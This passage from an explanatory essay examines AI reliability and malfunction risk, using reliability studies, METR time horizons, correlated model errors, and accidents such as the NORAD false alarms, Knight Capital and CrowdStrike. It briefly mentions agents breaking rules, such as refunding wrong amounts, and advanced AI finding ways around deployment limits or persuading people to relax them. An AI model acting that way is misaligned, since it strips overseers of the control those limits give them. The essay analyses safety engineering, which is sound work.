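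The prediction of industrial accidents also may not hold when developers reward the wrong thing. Hägele and colleagues divide bias into two parts. The first is the difference between what a model does and what its training rewarded, and the second is the difference between what its training rewarded and what the developers wanted. They believe the second part was negligible in their experiments, but they worry that it will come to dominate where the rewards are wrong, because greater capability reduces the other errors but not this one. That would be misalignment in Apollo's sense, and it resembles OpenAI's explanation of the Hugging Face attack. The paper therefore gives some reason to worry less about goals that nobody trained for, but no reason to expect that most serious failures will happen without the model pursuing a goal.

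### Reliability across model releases

The hot mess paper shows how a model's errors are made up, but not how dependable newer models are in practice. Rabanser and colleagues, whose measure of repeatability came up earlier, studied this with 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Their release dates cover about two years, from early 2024 to mid-2026. The agents worked on two sets of tasks. GAIA has 165 that involve browsing the web and handling files, while τ-bench simulates customer service for an airline. Rabanser and colleagues took their four dimensions of reliability from fields such as aviation and nuclear power:

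| Dimension | What it measures | How they tested it | Change across releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs have the same result, use similar steps and cost about the same | Five runs of every task | Little improvement; small models were often as consistent as large ones or more so |
| Robustness | Whether an agent copes with changes that shouldn't matter | Simulated tool failures, different data formats and reworded instructions | Most models coped well with failures and formats, but rewording still affected many of them |
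| Predictability | Whether an agent's confidence matches its success | The agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100 after each task | Confidence became more accurate on average, but on GAIA agents got no better at telling which of their answers were wrong |
| Safety | How often an agent breaks a rule, and how much harm this could do | Another model examined the record of each run | Violations became much rarer in the newest models |

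Accuracy rose steadily over the period. The overall reliability score, which averages the first three dimensions, rose moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues report safety separately because an average could hide a rare disaster. Even the newest models made mistakes with money, such as refunding the wrong amount, and these were the most common type of violation.

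Agents could be malfunctioning much less often than they did two years ago even if these scores have stayed flat. In the usual sense of the word, an agent that fails less often is more reliable, but Rabanser and colleagues deliberately designed their measures to be independent of accuracy. Their consistency score gives an agent 1 on a task that it always fails. If a better agent succeeds half the time, it scores 0, even though it fails half as often. The score returns to 1 only when the agent always succeeds.

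The score still matters to anyone who depends on an agent. If an agent has an 80 per cent chance of success on each attempt at a task, the chance that at least one of five attempts succeeds is 99.97 per cent, so it is easy to show that the agent can do the task. The chance that all five succeed is only 33 per cent. This second figure matters more to a company that processes refunds every day than to a researcher looking for one good solution.

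Models are not yet accurate enough to make separate measures of reliability unnecessary. Rabanser and colleagues accept that a perfectly accurate model would also be perfectly consistent, but they point out that current models are far from this and that researchers keep setting harder tasks. Two equally accurate agents can differ in how predictably they fail. If an agent always fails the same tasks, its developers can find the defect, and users can avoid giving it those tasks. When an agent's failures vary from run to run, nobody knows which results to check. The hot mess paper treats consistent failure as the worrying kind because it may reveal a wrong goal, but consistent failure is often easier to manage when the agent has the right goal.

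Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models may be less consistent because they have more ways to solve a problem. Switching off the deliberate randomness in a model's output doesn't make it fully repeatable, because the output can still vary with tiny rounding differences that depend on how busy the servers are. The researchers switched off this randomness wherever the provider allowed it, and results still varied.

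The study has a fairly narrow basis. It used one software set-up for each set of tasks and cut τ-bench to 26 tasks because an earlier review had found errors in the other 24. Including the faulty tasks made most agents look less predictable, partly because the test marked some correct answers as wrong, which made justified confidence look like overconfidence.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that familiar failures, such as fabricated information, are becoming less frequent. So it is reasonable to expect a newer model to fail less often than an older one at the same task. But the kind and number of tasks people give models change over time.

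### Fewer failures per use, but more uses

The total number of failures is the failure rate multiplied by the number of uses. If the rate halves while use grows tenfold, there are five times as many failures. At the hospital, ten invented doses in a million answers would become fifty in ten million.

The total number of errors is hard to keep down when improvement leads to wider use. A hospital, for example, is more likely to extend a system to other wards if the system makes fewer mistakes. The total isn't always the right figure to worry about, because 50 errors among ten million answers may do less harm than the human errors they replace. But if any single failure could trigger a disaster, the total matters more than the error rate.

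Improvement can also lead people to remove safeguards. Rabanser and colleagues observe that programmers have widely adopted AI assistants despite their imperfect reliability, because a person reviews the code before it takes effect. If an assistant makes a serious mistake in 10 per cent of its tasks and the reviewer catches nine out of ten, mistakes get through in 1 per cent of tasks. If a new version makes half as many mistakes and the company therefore drops the reviewer, mistakes get through in 5 per cent of tasks, five times as often as before.

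### Longer tasks

People also give better models longer tasks, and small chances of error add up over many steps. An agent that gets each step right 99.9 per cent of the time has only a 37 per cent chance of completing 1,000 steps without an error (0.999<sup>1,000</sup> ≈ 0.37). To raise that chance to 99 per cent, it could make no more than about one error per 100,000 steps. If developers make the agent ten times as reliable at each step and people give it tasks ten times as long, the chance of a flawless run remains 37 per cent.

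The same arithmetic makes small improvements valuable. Halving the error rate from 0.1 to 0.05 per cent per step raises the chance of completing 1,000 steps from 37 to 61 per cent.

These figures assume that errors are independent and that nobody corrects them. If errors cluster in a few runs, more runs will have none. Correction can help even more. If the agent notices and repairs nine out of ten errors before they do damage, its chance of success over 1,000 steps rises from 37 to 90 per cent. Hägele and colleagues also expect variance to build up over a long task unless something actively corrects it. They cite a study in which removing failed lines of thought from a model's reasoning made its answers more accurate, and infer that models are still poor at recovering from their own mistakes.

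METR measures progress on long tasks with a *time horizon*, the length of task that an AI agent can complete with a probability of 50 or 80 per cent. Length is how long the task takes a skilled person. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), METR put the 50 per cent horizon of an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and warned that its current tasks can't reliably measure longer horizons.

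The required success rate makes a great difference. If the risk of failure were the same for every hour of a task, the horizon for a success rate s would be

H<sub>s</sub> = H<sub>50</sub> × ln s / ln 0.5

where H<sub>50</sub> is the 50 per cent horizon. With an H<sub>50</sub> of 16 hours, the agent could do tasks of about five hours with 80 per cent success, but only tasks of about 14 minutes with 99 per cent success. Real horizons needn't follow this formula, because some short tasks are hard and agents can sometimes recover from mistakes. METR's 80 per cent figures are therefore a better guide than the formula, but they are still far from the success rates that a hospital or a power grid would need.

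These longer horizons are compatible with the hot mess paper, although one commenter on RobertM's post thought they made it absurd, since an agent could hardly complete longer tasks while becoming less coherent. If an agent used to fail each of a set of long tasks 80 per cent of the time and now fails each of them 20 per cent of the time, it has become much more useful. But by the squared-error calculation, its error-incoherence has risen from 0.2 to 0.8, which means its remaining failures are harder to reproduce.

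## Whether a malfunction can cause a catastrophe

Most malfunctions do little harm, however often they occur. A malfunction is far more dangerous if the system controls something hazardous, acts faster than people can intervene, shares its defect with many copies, or has effects that nobody can undo. No AI malfunction has yet caused a catastrophe, so the best evidence about these conditions comes from accidents with ordinary machines and software.

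### Authority over something dangerous

On 9 November 1979, screens at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), which watches for attacks on the United States and Canada, showed a massive Soviet missile attack. NORAD had been testing its computers with software that simulated such an attack, and the simulation had reached the live displays. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), NORAD's commander later acknowledged that nobody could reproduce exactly how this had happened. Ten fighter planes took off, as did the aircraft from which the president would command a nuclear war, though the president was not aboard. But satellites and radars showed no missiles. After six minutes, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists, leaders decided not to retaliate.

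A faulty 46-cent chip caused the next serious alarm. NORAD constantly sent test messages to other command posts in the format of a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. On 3 June 1980 the chip began to replace some of the zeros with twos. The Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers, saw two missiles on its display and, eighteen seconds later, 200. It soon ordered bomber crews to start their engines. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report to the US Senate, found that all the command posts recognised the error within minutes. The sensors had detected nothing, the numbers followed no logical pattern, and different command posts were seeing different numbers.

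Both malfunctions could put false numbers on a screen, but neither could launch a missile. Only people could do that, and they had separate evidence from satellites, which detect the heat of a rocket motor, and from radars, which track the missile itself. If an AI system decided whether to launch, that human safeguard would be gone. The separate evidence would help only if designers gave it to the system and made the system wait until the sources agreed.

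Leaving the decision with a person doesn't fully solve the problem. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) points out that officers gave great weight to random numbers on a display even though direct sensor data showed no attack. By one account, an officer at the Pentagon called a higher-level conference when everyone was already convinced that the alarm was false, and an airborne command post took off as a result. If the display had shown an assessment by a sophisticated AI system, a call to NORAD might not have settled the matter, because NORAD might not have known how the system reached that assessment.

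In the third case, on 26 September 1983, Soviet satellites falsely reported five American missile launches even though nothing had broken. In *False alarm, nuclear danger*, Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000) think that high clouds above a missile base in Montana had reflected sunlight into a satellite's sensors. Stanislav Petrov, the officer in charge of checking such warnings, judged the alarm false because he thought nobody would start a nuclear war with only five missiles.

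An AI system that had learned only to recognise rocket plumes couldn't have used Petrov's argument, which depends on knowing how wars start. A language model might well produce it, but nobody could be sure of that beforehand. There were also other barriers to a launch, since Petrov had at least three levels of command above him and Soviet forces would probably have waited for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory before launching anything. Those barriers would remain if an AI system took over only Petrov's job, but not if it took over the whole chain of command.

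### Speed beyond human intervention

The American trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes on 1 August 2012. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, a technician had installed new trading software on only seven of eight servers. The new software reused a switch that had once activated an old program, and the switch still activated that program on the eighth server. Years earlier, engineers had moved the code that let the old program detect when an order was complete, so it kept trading and turned 212 customer orders into more than four million trades.

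The loss grew by about $10 million a minute on average, so stopping after five minutes might have kept it near $50 million. Before the market opened, Knight's system had sent staff 97 emails mentioning the old program, but nobody acted on them. After trading went wrong, engineers removed the new software from the seven correctly updated servers, which made the problem worse because the old program could then run on all eight.

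People eventually stopped Knight's system, and they could also switch off an AI trader. Software that monitored the firm's total losses could shut it off sooner. But Knight's staff left their system running while they looked for the fault, and people would be even more reluctant to switch off an AI system if a city's electricity depended on it.

A missile attack would leave less time. In 1979 or 1980 (sources disagree), President Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, received a call in the middle of the night about 250 approaching missiles, and then another about 2,200. He was a minute away from calling the president when he learned that other warning systems showed nothing. He believed that the president would have three to seven minutes to decide on retaliation. In June 1980 NORAD gave an all-clear after about three minutes, soon enough for such a decision, but the alert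 procedures lasted 33 minutes.

### The same defect in many copies

The security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to its customers' Windows computers on 19 July 2024. The update required 21 pieces of information, but the program on the computers supplied only 20. Trying to read the missing one, the program read memory outside the permitted area and crashed the computer. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes. According to Microsoft, it had by then disabled about 8.5 million machines, less than 1 per cent of all Windows computers. The insurer Parametrix estimated that the largest American companies alone lost $5.4 billion.

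A shared defect can be dangerous even if it doesn't raise the average number of failures. Suppose 1,000 hospitals each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing their AI system in a given year. If the failures are independent, about one hospital a year loses its system, and nearby hospitals can take its patients. If every failure comes from a defect they all share, the average is still one hospital a year, but all 1,000 lose their systems together about once in a thousand years, and none can take another's patients.

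Copies of an AI model are most likely to fail together when the model makes the same error every time. If 1,000 copies meet a situation that the model always gets wrong, they all fail. If the model gets it wrong at random one time in five, about 200 fail. Hägele and colleagues expect very capable models to make inconsistent errors, which would be less dangerous in this respect.

Technicians ended the CrowdStrike outage, often by repairing computers one at a time. They could have done the same if those computers had been running AI systems, as long as companies still employed people who knew how. If companies had replaced the technicians with AI agents on the same machines, the agents would have stopped working too.

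### When safeguards fail together

Suppose a dangerous action has to get past three safeguards, each of which fails once in 1,000 demands. If they fail independently, all three fail together once in a billion demands (0.001³). But if 10 per cent of each safeguard's failures come from a cause that disables all three, such as a power cut, the result is very different. Engineers call this *common-cause failure* and can estimate its effect with the formula

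P ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)³

where p is the chance that a safeguard fails and β is the share of its failures that have a common cause. With p = 0.001 and β = 0.1, the first term is one in 10,000 and the second is less than one in a billion. The safeguards therefore all fail about once in 10,000 demands, 100,000 times as often as they would if they were independent.

A fourth safeguard with the same weakness would hardly help, because it would reduce only the second term. Cutting β from 10 to 1 per cent would make joint failure about a tenth as likely. In June 1980 several command posts received false warnings because one device prepared all their messages. The satellites and radars were a useful check because they didn't depend on that device.

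### How often different models make the same mistakes

A company might use a second AI model to check the first, but this helps less if the two models tend to make the same mistakes. GPT-2 and GPT-3 shared the SolidGoldMagikarp failure because they had the same vocabulary. A model with a different vocabulary could have caught that failure, but other errors are shared by a wider range of models.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) gave multiple-choice questions to 15 models. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3 per cent of the questions, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model. If the models erred independently, a majority vote would be right about 95 per cent of the time even if each model were right only 70 per cent of the time. At least one model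 answered correctly on 98.4 per cent of the questions, but there was no way to tell from the vote which model to trust.

In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind forecast the outcomes of 568 questions. The correlations between their errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82, where 1 is a perfect correlation. These figures probably exaggerate how much the models share a defect. When something surprising happens, every sensible forecaster is wrong in the same direction, and two forecasters who always said "50 per cent" would have perfectly correlated errors. The models may also have seen some of the answers in training.

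*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions, out of more than 12,000, that all 37 models it studied got wrong. On one question, they all chose the same wrong answer. But in some cases the models agreed because the test was flawed.

Buying models from different companies only partly prevents them from failing in the same way. According to *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026), models from different providers choose identical wrong answers more often than chance would predict. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more alike between models that shared a developer or basic design, and between models that were more accurate. The link with accuracy may be because when more accurate models err, they tend to choose the wrong answers closest to being right. If the pattern extends to safety-critical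 work, newer models will fail less often, but a second model will be less likely to catch the failures that remain.

Combining models can still be worthwhile. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites a study in which a majority vote among three versions of a program, all written by AI agents, cut the average number of failures from about 387 to 131. In another study it cites, mixing models improved reliability by less than half as much as would be expected if the models failed independently.

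### Irreversible effects

Technicians could restore the computers that CrowdStrike's update had disabled, but most of Knight's trades were final because the exchanges cancelled trades in only six stocks. Nobody can recall a ballistic missile after launch.

American procedures therefore put several reversible steps before the irreversible one. From the start of 1979 to the end of June 1980, Hart and Goldwater count 3,703 routine conferences about missile warnings and 147 about possible threats to North America. There were only four conferences at the next level, and the final conference, which would have included the president, never took place. Hart and Goldwater defend starting the bombers' engines on the grounds that it would have helped the bombers escape a real attack without committing them to a mission. An AI system with authority over only this step could not have launched an attack.

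But other people's reactions can make a reversible step dangerous. After the 1979 alarm, the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev wrote to Carter that it was "fraught with a tremendous danger". In 1980 journalists asked whether an American alert might cause a Soviet one, which might then alarm the Americans further. According to the National Security Archive, an American official could only say that he hoped Soviet safeguards were as good as American ones. If AI systems controlled the alerts on both sides, each could respond to the other before anyone had checked the original warning.

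| Accident | Authority over something dangerous | Too fast for people | Many copies | Irreversible effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983 | No, people made the decisions | No, but they had only minutes | No, though one source could feed several displays | No |
| Knight Capital | Yes, over the firm's money | Yes | One server, later eight | Mostly |
| CrowdStrike | Yes, over the core of customers' computers | Yes | Yes, 8.5 million | No, but repairs were slow |

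None of these accidents met all four conditions. A malfunction in an AI system that controlled power grids in many countries might meet them, because many people could die before anyone restored the electricity.

### Why most malfunctions stay small

People usually notice, contain and repair malfunctions. NORAD told the senators that its equipment might transmit false information two or three times a year. On 28 May 1980, six days before the alarm, one command post's display showed 2,020 missiles and another's showed 9,000. Both displays cleared within seconds, and nobody called a conference.

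The lack of a purpose also makes some errors easier to recognise. The faulty chip sent different numbers to different command posts, whereas someone faking an attack would have made the numbers agree.

The 1979 alarm was more convincing than the one caused by the faulty chip because somebody had designed the simulation to look like an attack. Some AI malfunctions may be similarly convincing. For example, a language model can invent a legal precedent that looks real even if it has no aim to deceive.

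The nuclear record is only partly reassuring. All four higher-level conferences ended without a war, but four successes are too few to establish a low risk. By the calculation for clean tests, they would be compatible with a failure rate as high as 53 per cent. Separate sensors are a better reason for confidence, but circumstances also helped. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* notes that low political tension in 1979 made people sceptical from the start. The political scientist Scott Sagan argues that officials might have reacted more strongly during a crisis, or if the Soviet Union had been testing missiles at the time.

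### Bounded catastrophe and extinction

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) defines a catastrophic risk as one of widespread and significant harm, such as several million deaths or severe disruption of the global order. An existential risk threatens to destroy humanity's long-term potential. None of the accidents caused harm on either scale.

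Apollo's lower limit for bounded loss of control is about $1.4 billion in damage. Knight Capital's loss was below that, but the CrowdStrike outage was well above it if Parametrix's estimate is roughly right. An ordinary software bug has therefore already done damage on that scale, and a bug in a widely used AI system could probably do the same. But even if CrowdStrike's program had been an AI system, the outage would not count as loss of control under the International AI Safety Report's definition, because the crashed computers had stopped operating.

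The evidence that a malfunction could cause millions of deaths is indirect. The false alarms show that a malfunction can start the process that leads to a decision about launching nuclear weapons, though people stopped it each time. If an AI system could launch missiles by itself, there would be far fewer safeguards to keep a similar malfunction from causing a launch.

The accidents provide almost no evidence about extinction. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) accept that AI could cause a catastrophe without hostility, but argue that evidence of severe disruption is not evidence of extinction. For humanity to go extinct, the harm would have to spread, people would have to fail to interrupt it, and their efforts to survive and recover would also have to fail. Each step needs its own evidence. People live in many places and under different conditions, so some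 might survive a disaster that destroyed whole countries.

A misaligned system might obstruct survivors' recovery, but a malfunctioning one would have no reason to. To cause extinction, a malfunction would probably have to start something that continued by itself, such as the spread of an engineered disease. Stix and colleagues mention another possibility, a nuclear winter that ruins harvests for a long time. The number of people who would survive that depends on climate and food, so it can't be estimated from software accidents.

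### Apollo's three limits

Stix and colleagues propose limiting a system's deployment context, affordances and permissions. These limits work whatever causes a malfunction, but they have drawbacks and can fail.

Stix and colleagues call a deployment context high-stakes if a malfunction there could have severe effects and complexity or a lack of time would make the failure likely to spread. Their examples are critical infrastructure, the military and AI research itself. They want anyone deploying a system, in any context, to first examine how a failure could affect connected systems. They would rule out direct AI control of nuclear weapons whatever the benefits and safeguards. With such limits, people lose what AI could have contributed, such as a grid controller that prevents blackouts. The limits can also fail gradually. If engineers use an AI system only to summarise maintenance reports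 but stop reading the reports themselves, the summaries in effect determine which turbines they repair.

An agent's affordances and permissions together determine what it can do. For example, an agent may have access to a social media site but permission only to read posts, not publish them. Stix and colleagues propose reviewing both whenever the risk changes. Keeping both to a minimum makes agents slower and less useful, because people have to approve or carry out whatever the agent isn't allowed to do.

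Such limits work only if something enforces them. Knight had set a $2 million limit for the account that received its unwanted trades, but no software stopped trading when the account exceeded it. In Anthropic's tests, the models had internet access even though their instructions stated that they did not.

Stix and colleagues think that, in the long term, the economic and strategic pressure that leads to a state of vulnerability could also weaken the limits. Advanced AI systems may also find ways around the limits or persuade people to relax them, though this is mainly a danger with misaligned systems.

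### Staged release, reversibility and diverse backups

Releasing an update to a small group of computers first can greatly limit the damage from a defect. If CrowdStrike had sent its faulty update to 1 per cent of the affected computers and waited two hours, the update would have disabled about 85,000 machines instead of 8.5 million. The company has since introduced staged releases for such updates. Staging causes delay, which matters for security software because the remaining computers stay exposed to new attacks. It can also miss defects that appear only after months, and the software has to be switched on in stages, not just installed in stages. Knight had copied its new software to the servers over several days, but switched it on everywhere on the same morning.

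Being able to reverse a failure limits the lasting damage. A company can keep backups, delay an action so that somebody can cancel it, or return to an earlier version of its software. Backups take up storage, though, and delays take time that isn't always available. A ten-minute wait may be acceptable before a large bank transfer, but not before disconnecting an overloaded power line. Reversal can also fail when it depends on the broken system. CrowdStrike corrected its update quickly, but many computers crashed before they could download the correction. Knight's attempt to return to its earlier software made its losses worse.

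Diverse backups reduce the chance that a system and its backup fail together. After the second false alarm of June 1980, NORAD switched to a backup computer with completely different hardware and software. The year after Petrov's alarm, the Soviet Union apparently began using another satellite to watch the American missile fields from a different angle, so that sunlight couldn't cause false alarms from both angles at once.

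Keeping testing separate from a live system is expensive. *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by the US Congress's audit office, GAO, describes a separate facility that NORAD built to keep test data from entering the live system again. In 1985 GAO told Congress that this facility, better test procedures and the repair of the 46-cent chip had together cost more than $16 million.

For AI, backups that use different methods are probably safer than several language models. A fixed dose limit, for example, doesn't share a model's training data. If a company relies on several models, *Builder, Defender, Breaker* recommends measuring how often they fail together, and again after every update. It also warns that even a varied group of models can't correct a mistake in the specification they all work from. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) instead tries to reduce shared errors during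 training while keeping each model accurate.

Every additional check can also block a correct action. If three checks each wrongly block 1 per cent of actions, and any of them can stop the system, together they wrongly block about 3 per cent. In a warning system, wrongly blocking an action could itself be disastrous. Hart and Goldwater asked whether the officers who handled false data well in June 1980 could have responded to a real attack that began with false data.
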